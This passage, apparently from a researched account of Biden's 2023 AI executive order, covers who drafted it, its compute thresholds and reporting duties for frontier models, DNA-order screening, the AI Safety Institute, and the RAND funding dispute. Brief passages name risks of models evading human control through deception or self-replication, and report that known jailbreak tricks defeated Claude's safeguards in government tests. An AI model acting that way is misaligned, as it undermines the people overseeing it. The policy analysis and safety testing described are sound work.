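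Biden signed the order the following Monday in the East Room, in front of about 200 people from the AI world. Buchanan remembered him returning to the lectern afterwards to tell the audience that the government would need all of them. Agencies had between 90 days and a year to finish most of their tasks, and the safety and security work was due first.

### What came from the AI Bill of Rights

The Blueprint's influence on the order is clearest in the sections on civil rights, consumers and the government's own use of AI. Each of the Blueprint's five principles has some counterpart in the order.

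| Principle in the 2022 Blueprint | Closest counterpart in the 2023 order |
|---|---|
| Safe and effective systems | Testing standards, and safeguards for AI in healthcare |
| Protection from algorithmic discrimination | Instructions on housing, hiring, public benefits and criminal justice |
| Data privacy | Review of the personal data that agencies buy, and research on privacy technology |
| Notice and explanation | A requirement for agencies to tell people when they use AI in ways that affect them |
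| Human alternatives and fallback | Human review and remedies when an agency's AI produces an adverse decision |

The clearest link between the Blueprint and the order is in the instructions to OMB on how agencies should manage risky uses of AI. The order lists minimum practices, including notice and human review, and names two sources for them, the Blueprint and a framework for managing AI risks from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. These practices went further than the Blueprint because agencies had to follow them. The two texts' shared concern with discrimination and privacy doesn't prove that one came from the other, since almost any Democratic order on AI would have covered both subjects.

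Buchanan called the order a narrower and more concrete version of the Blueprint's vision. That description fits the parts on rights, but it fits less well for the measures on immigration and research, or for the safety reports on powerful models, which draw more on the voluntary commitments and worries about weapons. The Blueprint covers how a landlord, hospital or employer should treat a person when software helps make the decision, while the reporting rules apply much earlier, when a company is still developing a model.

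At CSIS, Gregory Allen mentioned a panellist who thought the Blueprint and the order seemed to come from a different administration than the 2024 memorandum. Buchanan replied that "the same people" wrote the documents. That can't be quite right about the Blueprint, as he partly acknowledged by crediting it to Nelson and her team. Venkatasubramanian had left OSTP in the summer of 2022, Nelson left in February 2023 and Macgillivray in June. Much of the Blueprint's approach survived, which is more notable because the people best placed to defend it had left before the drafting was finished.

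Outside pressure helps to explain the order's long passages on workers and discrimination. Boak and O'Brien reported that labour and civil rights groups, allies of the Democrats, pushed the White House hard to deal with the harms AI was already causing. The American Civil Liberties Union met officials to press for holding the industry accountable. In June Biden told civil society advocates at a San Francisco hotel, "Take as long as you need." The passages are roughly what these groups wanted, although Biden's advisers may have wanted them too.

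### Who did what

Bruce Reed has the best claim to have been in charge. Common Sense Media's *White House AI Chief Bruce Reed to Head Common Sense AI* describes him as leading the government-wide effort that produced both the commitments and the order. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, was announcing that it had hired him and so was likely to be generous, but the official record also supports the claim. The order set up a White House AI Council to oversee the work and made the deputy chief of staff for policy, Reed's position, its chair. By January 2024 he was convening top officials from across the government, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024). He also explained Biden's thinking to the press, telling the Associated Press that the president had watched a *Mission: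 Impossible* film at Camp David about a rogue AI and found "plenty more to worry about".

Jeff Zients, who became White House chief of staff in February 2023, pushed for the work to move quickly. He told CNN that "You've got to measure time in weeks", and an official called him an "accelerator". Some of this is Zients's own account, but several people familiar with the work also gave him credit, and his arrival fits the timing. His support also mattered after the signing. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Henshall that Trump's 2019 order on AI had lacked backing from senior officials and that only one department had carried it out properly. The 2023 order had the support of the president, the vice president and the chief of staff.

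**Elizabeth Kelly** has the best-documented role of any drafter. She was a lawyer on the staff of the National Economic Council, which coordinates economic policy in the White House. TIME's *Elizabeth Kelly* (2024) calls her one of the order's lead drafters, and an official had earlier told TIME that she was involved from the beginning. The Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* describes her as "a driving force behind the domestic components" and lists competition, privacy, workers and consumers as her subjects. In the same announcement, Reed and Lael Brainard, who ran the council, praised her work on the order. In CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety*, Kelly claimed to be "one of the driving forces".

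The press release about Kelly's appointment is unusually specific about what she did and attributes its praise to her superiors by name, though such releases are always flattering.

The role of **Arati Prabhakar** and OSTP in the drafting is less clear. Prabhakar gave the demonstration, and her office contained the National AI Initiative Office, which Congress had created, as she reminded a House committee in *Testimony of Arati Prabhakar* (Prabhakar, 2023). But according to TIME's profile, her work "really started after the order was issued". That probably understates OSTP's role, since the office had written the Blueprint and still listed Buchanan on its staff. It suggests, though, that Prabhakar was more an adviser to the president than a manager of the draft.

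Jake Sullivan's NSC staff worked on the cybersecurity risks of AI and on agreeing international norms through the G7, according to Diamond. Diamond's description dates from June and names nobody below Sullivan. The NSC must have commented on the security provisions, but it is unclear how much of them it wrote. RAND, a research organisation, also contributed to the order, and its involvement later caused a dispute.

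The Washington Examiner's *Barack Obama has been working for months* (2023) reported that both Obama's office and the White House had confirmed that he helped shape the administration's approach. He spoke with Biden by phone and then over lunch in June. At Biden's request, he then joined several conversations with Zients, Reed and Sullivan. He also talked to company leaders, academics, advocates and Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, and pressed the companies on discrimination as well as national security.

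ABC's article describes Obama's role in the order as meetings and advice. It doesn't describe him writing or editing a provision, although its headline said he helped "draft" the order. Most of the details came from his own aides. His support was still useful to the White House because a former president can get a chief executive on the phone and has no department's interests to protect.

The contemporary reports by Diamond, Boak and O'Brien, Landers and Barr, Henshall and the Washington Examiner do not mention Ben Buchanan. His absence suggests he was not the order's public face, but it is weak evidence about his work on the text. Kelly was certainly a lead drafter, and the same reports do not mention her either. The White House required the official who previewed the order for reporters to remain anonymous, and staff at Buchanan's level are rarely named in the press while a document is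 being written.

The evidence for Buchanan's role in the drafting is mostly his title and his own statements. From June he was the chief of staff's AI specialist, working in the office that steered the work. He attended the meeting with senators the day after the signing, and he later discussed the order's legal authorities, deadlines and health provisions in detail from memory. The Federalist Society repeats the Berkman Klein Center's description of his role, but this is hardly independent evidence, since speakers usually supply their own biographies. His praise of Kelly as a key partner suggests that the two shared the work.

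No drafter has publicly given a section-by-section account of who wrote the order. The Commerce Department credits Kelly with the domestic components, and Buchanan had spent years writing about AI and national security, so he probably did more than Kelly on the security components. But he told ChinaTalk that his special adviser's job had given him more control on the domestic side, so the two cannot have divided the work strictly into domestic and security parts.

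## How frontier risk was written into the 2023 order

Section 4 of the 2023 order, on safety and security, contains almost all of its provisions on frontier models. It assigned most of its tasks to the Commerce Department and its agency NIST, and others to Energy, Homeland Security, Defense and OSTP. The requirement that AI developers report to the government, which RAND helped propose, caused much of the later argument, though it takes up less than a page in the Federal Register (2023).

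### Which models the order covered

AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) reproduces the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. Such a model must learn from broad data, generally by self-supervision, which means finding patterns in raw material (for instance by predicting the next word) without people labelling it first. It must also have at least tens of billions of parameters and be usable in a wide range of contexts. It must also perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does.

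The order gives three examples of such tasks. A model might make it much easier for non-experts to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might enable powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically. Or it might evade human control through deception or concealment. The third danger differs from the other two because it comes from the model's own behaviour and doesn't require a malicious user.

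A model still counts even if its developer has added safeguards to keep users away from its dangerous abilities. This is sensible because users regularly find ways around safeguards, and anyone who has a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can remove the safeguards.

The definition is hard to apply before a model is trained, because finding out whether the model helps a non-expert make a weapon requires testing it. The order therefore needed a measure that a company could calculate beforehand, and the drafters chose compute.

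### The thresholds

The order told the Commerce secretary to define which models and computing clusters were subject to reporting, and to update the definition regularly. Until the secretary did so, these thresholds applied:

| What had to be reported | Interim threshold |
|---|---|
| Any model | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations in training |
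| A computing cluster in a single data centre | A theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, with network links of over 100 gigabits per second |

An operation here is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. A common rule of thumb, also used in the 2020 scaling-laws paper, is that training takes about six operations per parameter per token (a word or piece of a word) the model reads. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and read about 300 billion tokens, so by this rule its training took roughly 3 × 10^23 operations. The general threshold was around 300 times higher.

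The thresholds for models and clusters fit together. A cluster exactly at its threshold, running at full speed, would reach the model threshold in

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days.

Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. At 40 percent of full speed, the same run takes

10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^20) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days.

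A cluster just large enough to require reporting could train a reportable model in about a month. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, performs about 10^15 operations per second in the number format usually used for training at the time, so such a cluster needed roughly 100,000 of them. A company with a tenth as many chips would not have to report its cluster, but it would have to report a model trained with 10^26 operations, which would take it more than nine months.

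The same cluster would pass the biological threshold in about 42 minutes. The drafters presumably set that threshold a thousand times lower than the general one because models of genes and proteins are usually much smaller than chatbots, and because their training data is a reason for concern. But a model trained only on genetic sequences doesn't fit the order's definition very well, since it hardly counts as "trained on broad data" and may have far fewer than tens of billions of parameters. Commerce later proposed to handle these models in a separate survey.

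The general threshold was also above the compute used to train existing models. As late as September 2024, the Commerce Department judged in the Federal Register (2024) that it exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". The drafters were in effect preparing for the next generation of models. Several officials besides Buchanan were already convinced that compute was important, so the order's use of a compute threshold is weak evidence that he chose the figures.

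### What companies had to report

A company developing a dual-use foundation model, or showing an intent to develop one, had to keep the government informed about:

- any training under way or planned, and how the company protected it against intruders and hackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done to make the model safer.

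A model's weights matter so much because they are stored in a file, and a thief who copies the file has the whole model without paying for any of the training.

NIST had 270 days to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on four subjects: whether the model made biological weapons easier for non-state groups to obtain, whether it could find and exploit software flaws, whether it could use tools to influence real or virtual events, and whether it could copy or spread itself. Chemical and nuclear weapons are in the definition but not in this list. Owners of large clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. A separate provision covered foreign customers who train large models on American cloud services.

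The government could not use the reporting duty to stop a training run or delay a release, so it did not amount to a licence. Buchanan stressed to the Washington AI Network that it "doesn't limit what they can develop". He also said that it held companies accountable for doing the safety tests, and that the government would receive the information before they released their systems. The order's text is weaker on both points. It requires companies to report the results of any tests they run but doesn't require them to run any, and it doesn't tie the reports to a release date. The difference may have been small in practice, because every leading developer was already testing its models and a company that reported no tests could have expected difficult questions.

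### Using the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act lets the president demand information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. Earlier orders had delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which had passed it to its Bureau of Industry and Security, the bureau that runs export controls. The bureau already used it to survey important industries on subjects such as employment, supply chains and research.

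Commerce set out its legal argument for applying this power to AI in the Federal Register. It said that makers of military equipment, intelligence sensors and cybersecurity software already used AI, and that frontier models could make their products much better, so military suppliers would need such models to remain competitive. Commerce argued that the government had to know whether American companies were building enough of these models, whether the models worked reliably, and whether an enemy could sabotage or steal them. It said the government also had to know what dangerous abilities the models had, because an adversary might use similar ones against the United States.

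The argument is strongest on reliability and security. If an aircraft manufacturer will depend on a model, the government has an obvious reason to ask how often the model fails. The argument is less convincing on whether a model can copy itself. Commerce answered that such results would show whether the defence industry needed investment to counteract dangerous abilities, but this looks like a justification devised to fit a list that the White House had already settled.

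Critics who allege legal overreach can accept that the Defense Production Act allows industrial surveys and still object that the White House was using one to supervise the safety of a commercial product, something Congress had never voted for. The administration's best reply was that it asked only for information, which the act plainly allows it to demand. A court might well have accepted that, but in June 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, so a challenge would have had a better chance after that. No company is known to have brought one.

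On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop such models. Their answers are secret because the act forbids the government to publish business information collected this way unless the president decides that withholding it would harm the national defence. The subjects of the questions are public, but outsiders cannot judge how complete or useful the answers were. Since almost no model had crossed the threshold, much of the first round of answers probably concerned plans and security measures.

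### The proposed rule and its costs

On 11 September 2024 Commerce proposed to make this one-time survey a regular requirement. Each quarter, a company would email the Bureau of Industry and Security if it was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations or acquiring a large enough computing cluster, or planned to within six months. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company that stopped such work would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting. Bureau officials said the information would help ensure that the technology could withstand cyberattacks and carried a limited risk of misuse by foreign adversaries or non-state groups.

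Commerce kept the 10^26 threshold but adjusted the other measures. It raised the network speed that defines a cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would exclude some slower systems. It also dropped the requirement that all the machines be in one data centre, so a company could not avoid reporting by spreading a cluster over several buildings. And it clarified that training includes fine-tuning, the later stages in which developers adjust a model's behaviour.

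Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies would exceed the thresholds, and that complying with the rule would take 5,000 hours a year in total. If 15 companies shared that work, each would spend about 333 hours a year on it, or 42 working days. Buchanan has cited one chief executive's much lower estimate of about one employee-day a year, although the chief executive may have had a simpler exercise in mind. The objection to the paperwork is weak because even the government's figure amounts to only two and a half full-time jobs across the industry, in companies that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a single model.

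Companies had better reasons to worry. The bureau would hold a record of where the largest clusters were and how each company guarded its weights, which a foreign intelligence service would want to steal. Commerce called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it. Companies could also reasonably wonder how far the bureau's questions would expand over the next five years. Commerce had listed a fourth subject alongside the order's three, "other information" about safety, reliability or risks to national security, and said the order required it, although the order contains no such item.

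The rule never took effect. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) still listed it as a proposal in mid-November 2024, and two months later Trump revoked the order it was based on.

### Weapons and the screening of DNA orders

Besides asking companies what they had found, the order required the government to study for itself how AI might help people make weapons. The Energy Department, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, had 270 days to produce a plan for tools that test whether a model's answers pose a nuclear, chemical or biological threat, among other dangers. The tools had to account for abilities that models would probably have in the near future. Homeland Security had 180 days to study how people might misuse AI to make such weapons, and to recommend any rules needed on training, releasing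 or using models. The Defense Department had to commission a study of AI and biological risk from the National Academies, which advise the government on science.

Biological weapons received by far the most attention, and the most practical measure concerns screening orders for DNA. Laboratories commonly order DNA by sending a sequence to a company, which makes the molecule and ships it. Someone who wanted to make a dangerous virus might order parts of it the same way. To screen an order, the company compares it with a list of dangerous sequences and checks who the customer is. Many firms already did this voluntarily, but a customer with bad intentions could look for one that didn't.

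The order introduced screening in stages. OSTP first had to write a framework for identifying dangerous genetic sequences, checking customers, and reporting suspicious orders. NIST was to work out the technical details with the industry. Within 180 days of the framework, every agency that funds life-science research had to require its grant holders to buy only from suppliers that followed it. Homeland Security would then test whether the screening worked, for example by trying to get dangerous orders past it, and report the results every year. OSTP published the framework in April 2024.

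The government had no power to order DNA companies to screen, so it relied on its importance as a customer. Most companies would probably comply, because few can afford to lose the business of every federally funded laboratory. But a private buyer could still buy from a supplier that ignored the framework.

The reasoning resembles the case for chip controls. Information about a virus spreads easily, whether from a published paper or a chatbot, while DNA is a physical product sold by a limited number of suppliers. Screening would be useful even if fears about AI turned out to be exaggerated, since a person can order a dangerous sequence without help from a model.

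The drafters were more cautious about models whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Once the weights are public, nobody can recall them, yet open models also help researchers and small companies. The order did not restrict these models, but asked the Commerce Department to consult the public and write a report. In its July 2024 report, Commerce advised the government to monitor the risks and did not recommend restrictions for the time being.

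Section 4 also required the Defense and Homeland Security departments to try using AI to find and fix flaws in government software. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that he had been "a big advocate" of DARPA's competition on the same problem.

### The AI Safety Institute

Section 4 assigns the work on testing standards to NIST and does not mention an AI Safety Institute. Vice President Harris announced the institute in London two days after Biden signed the order. It would sit inside NIST and do much of this work. Elizabeth Kelly moved from the White House to lead it in February 2024.

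Buchanan told the Washington AI Network that the institute would publish guidance on matters such as how to test whether a model makes biological weapons easier to develop, and that the Bureau of Industry and Security would base its compulsory reporting questions on that guidance. The institute could stay on friendly terms with the companies while another part of the same department used the legal power to require answers. The institute released its first draft guidance on the misuse of frontier models in July 2024, on the order's deadline.

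The reports gave the government only the results of companies' own tests. To run its own, the government needed access to the models, which the order did not require companies to provide. Buchanan said in June 2024 that companies had promised early access and that testing would begin that summer. In August the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it examine major new models before and after release. The institute and its British counterpart then tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, looking mainly at biology, hacking and software development. In the tests, publicly known tricks defeated Claude's built-in safeguards in most cases.

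That result shows the value of outside testing, because a company has little reason to publicise such a weakness. But a company could refuse to sign or withdraw later, and the institute could not block the release of a model that tested badly. The approach outlasted the administration. According to Lawfare, the institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed pre-release testing agreements with frontier companies in 2026.

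### How much of the order was about frontier risk

The parts of the order on testing and reporting, weapons and open models take up about six of its 36 pages in the Federal Register. They are in section 4, which is the longest section and fills about a quarter of the order. Much of that section covers other subjects, including labels for AI-generated content and tools to prevent AI from producing child sexual abuse material or fake intimate images of real people. In 2023 many researchers and campaigners complained that fear of future catastrophes was distracting governments from the harm AI was already doing, such as biased hiring software. The space the order gives to each subject is little evidence that the White House was distracted in this way.

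The order begins with eight principles, and safety and security is only the first. The others are innovation and competition, support for workers, civil rights, consumer protection, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and American leadership abroad. Each principle has its own section later in the order. The civil rights section covers discrimination in housing and criminal justice, and the consumer protection section covers health and education. Most of the order's text is therefore about how people and institutions use AI now or will soon.

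AGORA classifies the order as applying primarily to the government rather than the private sector. The main exception is the requirement in section 4 that companies building very large models report to the Commerce Department. Companies selling biased hiring software had no similar new duty, although agencies were to issue guidance that might affect them. Critics could therefore fairly say that the administration had used its strongest legal power on the more speculative danger.

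There was a legal reason for the difference. The Defense Production Act is about national defence, and no lawyer could plausibly have used it to regulate a landlord's screening software. Existing civil rights and consumer laws already covered much of that conduct, while no law required anyone to tell the government that they were training a model that might help with a biological weapon. The order used the Act to make perhaps a dozen rich companies report to the government. The instructions on the government's own use of AI, which required notice and human review, could have changed decisions about benefits or medical care for millions of people.

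### Whether compute is a good measure of risk

When Commerce asked for comments on its rule, Omaar (2024) objected to the computing thresholds in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank. The general complaint is that compute measures how much work went into a model, while the government cares about what the model can do. Better algorithms let a developer get the same abilities from less compute. Developers can also train a small model on a large one's answers, or let a model work longer on each problem after training, and a training threshold doesn't account for either.

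Compute has practical advantages that are hard to match. A company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, and an outsider can check the figure against the number of chips and the time they ran. The threshold also exempts universities and small companies without anyone arguing over whether their models are dangerous. On this view, the government uses compute only to decide whom to question, and then relies on the tests to show how dangerous a model is. That defence holds as long as the most capable models also take the most compute.

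Figures that Anthropic released in December 2026 weaken it considerably. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Many used considerably less, and the totals include the later stages of training, as backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. Kaplan was the first-named author of the 2020 paper that did much to persuade Buchanan of the importance of compute. A Chinese-language report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), says that the paper's second-named author, Sam McCandlish, who is also at Anthropic, attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and said that a 10^26 threshold on its own could miss some highly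 capable models.

The word "most" allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have exceeded 10^26. If so, the 2023 threshold would still have covered the company's strongest systems but missed others capable enough to matter. Nesov also gave a rough example of how quickly a threshold goes out of date. He guessed that if Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations, methods that became available in 2026 could produce an equally good model with about a third as many, which would put it right at the threshold.

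The 2024 rule would have coped with this better than its 10^26 threshold alone would have. A company would have had to notify Commerce after a single training run above the threshold, but Commerce could then have asked about all the company's work on dual-use foundation models, including those below the threshold, because the rule defined such models by their abilities and size, with no minimum training compute. The rule would still have missed an efficient developer that never crossed the threshold, and given Anthropic's figures, such a developer is much easier to imagine now than it was in 2023.

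The drafters also expected the thresholds to become outdated, so they called for regular updates. McCandlish says that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers since June 2026, and that the change would probably affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because it believes its training is more efficient. The cluster threshold would have to fall too. A cluster a tenth the size of the one in the order could complete a run of 10^25 operations in about 29 days at 40 percent of full speed, and nobody would have had to report that cluster. Each reduction would bring more companies under the rule, and cheaper chips would do the same even if the threshold didn't change. At some point the rule would lose its main attraction, which was that it burdened almost no one.

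Measuring ability directly would avoid this, but there is no agreed way to do it. Kaplan considers setting a limit based on a model's loss after the first stage of training, but sees drawbacks. Loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, the second stage, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. In 2026, when Trump signed an order on testing frontier models before release, officials decided to classify the benchmarking process. *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier* records that Dean Ball, who had earlier worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, bet they were hiding that they would not be able to agree on a better threshold than 10^26.

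## The dispute over RAND, donor funding and borrowed staff

In December 2023, about six weeks after Biden signed the executive order, Politico reported that RAND researchers had strongly influenced the order's requirements for AI developers. It also reported that RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. VentureBeat covered the story within days, somewhat embarrassed that it had just quoted RAND researchers on the security of model weights without mentioning who funded them. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, began an investigation.

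Together, the accusations are that a billionaire who had invested in Anthropic funded two think tanks, that the think tanks supplied the White House with staff and text, and that Anthropic got the policies it wanted. RAND says it helped with the order. There is no direct evidence that donors told anyone what to write. Whether Anthropic benefited depends a good deal on the policy.

### The people and the money

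Jason Matheny connects most of the organisations involved. He founded CSET, worked in the White House from March 2021 to June 2022, and hired Buchanan while there. RAND's *Jason Matheny* (2023) dates his start as its president to July 2022, so he had left government more than a year before Biden signed the order. Jeff Alstott, who had worked with him at OSTP and the NSC, joined RAND the same year.

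Open Philanthropy's money came mostly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. These are its main gifts to the two think tanks before the order:

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | CSET | $55 million | Over five years, to launch the centre |
| August 2021 | CSET | $38.92 million | Over three years, for general support |
| April 2023 | RAND | $5.5 million | For Matheny to spend as he chose |
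| October 2023 | RAND | $10.5 million | For Matheny to spend as he chose |

The CSET figures come from Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* and Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*. CSET received a smaller grant between those two, in January 2021. CSET announced that its main funder's support had passed $100 million, slightly more than the $97 million the Washington Examiner reported for 2019 to 2021.

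The two gifts to RAND total the $16 million that Cruz later cited. According to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, Matheny divided the larger one among a training programme in technology policy, RAND's graduate school, a new centre for China studies and a fund for research on emerging technology. That gift arrived in the month Biden signed the order, too late to have paid for much of the drafting. In the years after the order, Open Philanthropy gave RAND more, including $6 million for its Technology and Security Policy Center, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center*.

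Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first fundraising round, which raised $124 million in early 2021, around the time Matheny and Buchanan entered the White House. His stake reportedly grew to about $500 million. In 2025 he transferred it to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving that November. Holden Karnofsky, one of its leaders, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

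Matheny was himself one of five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose some of the company's directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the arrangements are meant to keep trustees from having a financial interest in the company. Matheny had already left when Cruz wrote in September 2024 that he still held the seat. An Anthropic notice, reproduced in the LessWrong post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, says he stepped down in December 2023 "to preempt any potential conflicts of interest" with RAND's policy work. But he was still a trustee when Biden signed the order in October 2023, and his reason for leaving already applied then.

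### How the government borrows staff

The Office of Personnel Management's guide *Intergovernment Personnel Act* explains how federal agencies borrow staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA). The borrowing agency, the employee and the home institution sign a written agreement for up to two years, which the agency can extend by two more. The employee remains employed by the home institution and can return to the old job or a comparable one. The agency and the home institution negotiate how to split the cost, so the government may pay all, some or none of it.

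Agencies do not need the personnel office's approval for agreements to borrow staff, and since 1997 they have not had to send it the agreements. Cruz reasonably objected that this kept Congress and the public from knowing who was working for the government and who was paying them.

Federal law normally forbids anyone but the government to pay a federal employee for government work, but staff borrowed under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act are an exception. *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Summary* (Cusick, 2006), a memo by the head of the Office of Government Ethics, explains that the home institution may pay some or all of their salary because the act expressly allows it. A nonprofit can therefore lawfully pay the salary of an employee it lends to the White House.

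Buchanan's arrangement was different because taxpayers, not Open Philanthropy, paid for his work in government. The government reimbursed Georgetown for his salary and benefits, as shown by documents that the Washington Examiner obtained under the Freedom of Information Act and reported on 17 April 2026. Open Philanthropy had funded the centre he came from, which is a weaker connection than paying his White House salary would have been.

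Other cases fit the critics' description better. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022), written for a privacy group, described how Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic initiative of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, indirectly paid Marc Aidinoff's salary while he worked at OSTP. Open Philanthropy also funds the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places fellows in government and had Matheny on its board. In the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, a critic called such placements a conflict of interest because the fellows might work on policies that interest their funders. Horizon replied that its programme does not pursue particular policy goals or screen applicants for ideology.

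The dates of Buchanan's agreement are not public, so it is unclear whether he was still on loan from Georgetown when he worked on the 2023 order. An agreement that ran to the four-year limit could have covered nearly his whole time in government.

Borrowed staff must follow most of the ethics rules that apply to other federal employees. Without a waiver or exemption, they may not work on a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or those of their home institution. This would stop a professor on loan from steering a research contract to his university. But the list of covered interests in Cusick's memo does not include the university's donors or companies those donors have invested in.

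Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules", and no one has produced evidence that he broke any. But his critics mainly object to a relationship that the conflict-of-interest law barely covers, so complying with the law does not settle the argument. He also said that he "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff", which addresses their complaint more directly.

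He also pointed out that both Biden and Trump had used the IPA to hire AI experts. The practice is common outside AI, too. The National Science Foundation alone sought money in one budget request to help support 1,630 IPA positions, and the personnel office thinks agencies use the law too little. This makes Buchanan's arrangement look routine, though it doesn't mean every such arrangement is wise.

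### What Cruz alleged

In July 2024, Cruz wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the Commerce Department, the National Science Foundation and the Transportation Department. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin* announced the letters. Cruz noted that agencies reported finishing the order's early tasks on time although they had hired only 150 people into AI roles, and he suspected that borrowed staff had done the rest of the work.

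The letter to the National Science Foundation, dated 1 July and released by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), mentions the more ordinary possibilities that agencies paused other projects or gave existing employees more to do. These explanations probably account for a good part of the work, since much of the order called for reports and guidance, which civil servants write all the time.

Cruz also said that large technology companies were "influencing the Biden administration's AI policy from the inside". He named Moskovitz, citing a press report that Moskovitz's money was paying for fellows at the NSC and the Defense and Commerce departments. A footnote listed two officials who had worked in the industry. Tantum Collins of the NSC, the "Teddy" Collins of the early group on chip controls, had worked at Google DeepMind. Paul Christiano of the AI Safety Institute had been a researcher at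 OpenAI and, until April 2024, an Anthropic trustee. Cruz's argument did not mention Buchanan.

Later that year, Cruz widened the campaign to foreign groups. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) reports that he asked the Justice Department to investigate whether groups such as Britain's Centre for the Governance of AI should have registered as foreign agents.

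### What RAND contributed to the order

Cruz set out the case against RAND in a letter to Matheny dated 13 September 2024 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He wrote that, days before the signing, Matheny had "openly admitted" that RAND had helped the White House draft the order. A RAND spokesperson later described the help more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz preferred Politico's account, in which RAND's senior information scientist and others had supplied "substantial" written drafts and been particularly involved in section 4, on safety and security. VentureBeat identifies the scientist as Alstott.

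The letter relies heavily on Politico's reporting and adds little that Cruz's staff found themselves. But Matheny and the RAND spokesperson both acknowledged that RAND had given the White House material for the order, and they disagree with Politico only about how much and how finished it was. This difference may matter less than either side suggests, because a detailed recommendation can determine most of what a provision does, and even a polished draft still needs approval from the departments and the lawyers.

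Cruz also cited Alstott's testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023, saying that the order contained all six of Alstott's recommendations. The hearing took place less than six weeks before the signing, when the White House had already been working on the order for months. Alstott may have been recommending measures that he knew were already in the draft, or that many specialists favoured. The match would be expected if RAND had supplied the provisions, but it does not show that they originated there.

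Sella Nevo, who directed RAND's Meselson Center, which works on biological threats and emerging technologies, told VentureBeat that neither he nor his centre was directly involved in the order or knew about it. He also said that the provisions on protecting model weights came from the companies' voluntary commitments, which were made months before RAND published its report on the subject. That is a good reason to doubt that RAND invented those provisions. But Nevo was speaking only for his own small centre, not for Alstott or Matheny, who both co-wrote the model-weights report with him.

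Nevo thought his centre's work might have indirectly influenced other parts of the order. He didn't say which, but section 4's requirement for screening DNA orders is a plausible candidate, because the centre had studied such screening.

He also objected to Politico's "conspiratorial tone". RAND has advised policymakers for decades, he said, and "It is literally what we do." He has a point, since labour and civil rights groups had also pressed the White House about the order, and its reporting rules were partly based on promises the AI companies had negotiated. But the public had good reason to want to know which passages RAND had proposed, and the White House could have disclosed them at the time.

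Cruz asked Matheny to explain RAND's role in detail by 27 September and to list everyone at RAND who had advised the government on the order. It is unclear whether Matheny answered. RAND's drafts are not public, and no one has publicly named the White House official who received them. Buchanan is an obvious guess, since Matheny had hired him and he was now the chief of staff's specialist on AI, but Elizabeth Kelly or the NSC staff would have been equally natural contacts.

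The rest of the letter is weaker. Cruz called section 4 a plan to control speech and linked it to RAND's earlier research on misinformation. The section does deal with labels for AI-generated content, but the reporting rules that RAND is said to have shaped cover weapons, hacking and models that copy themselves, not the opinions a model may express.

### Whether donors directed the policy

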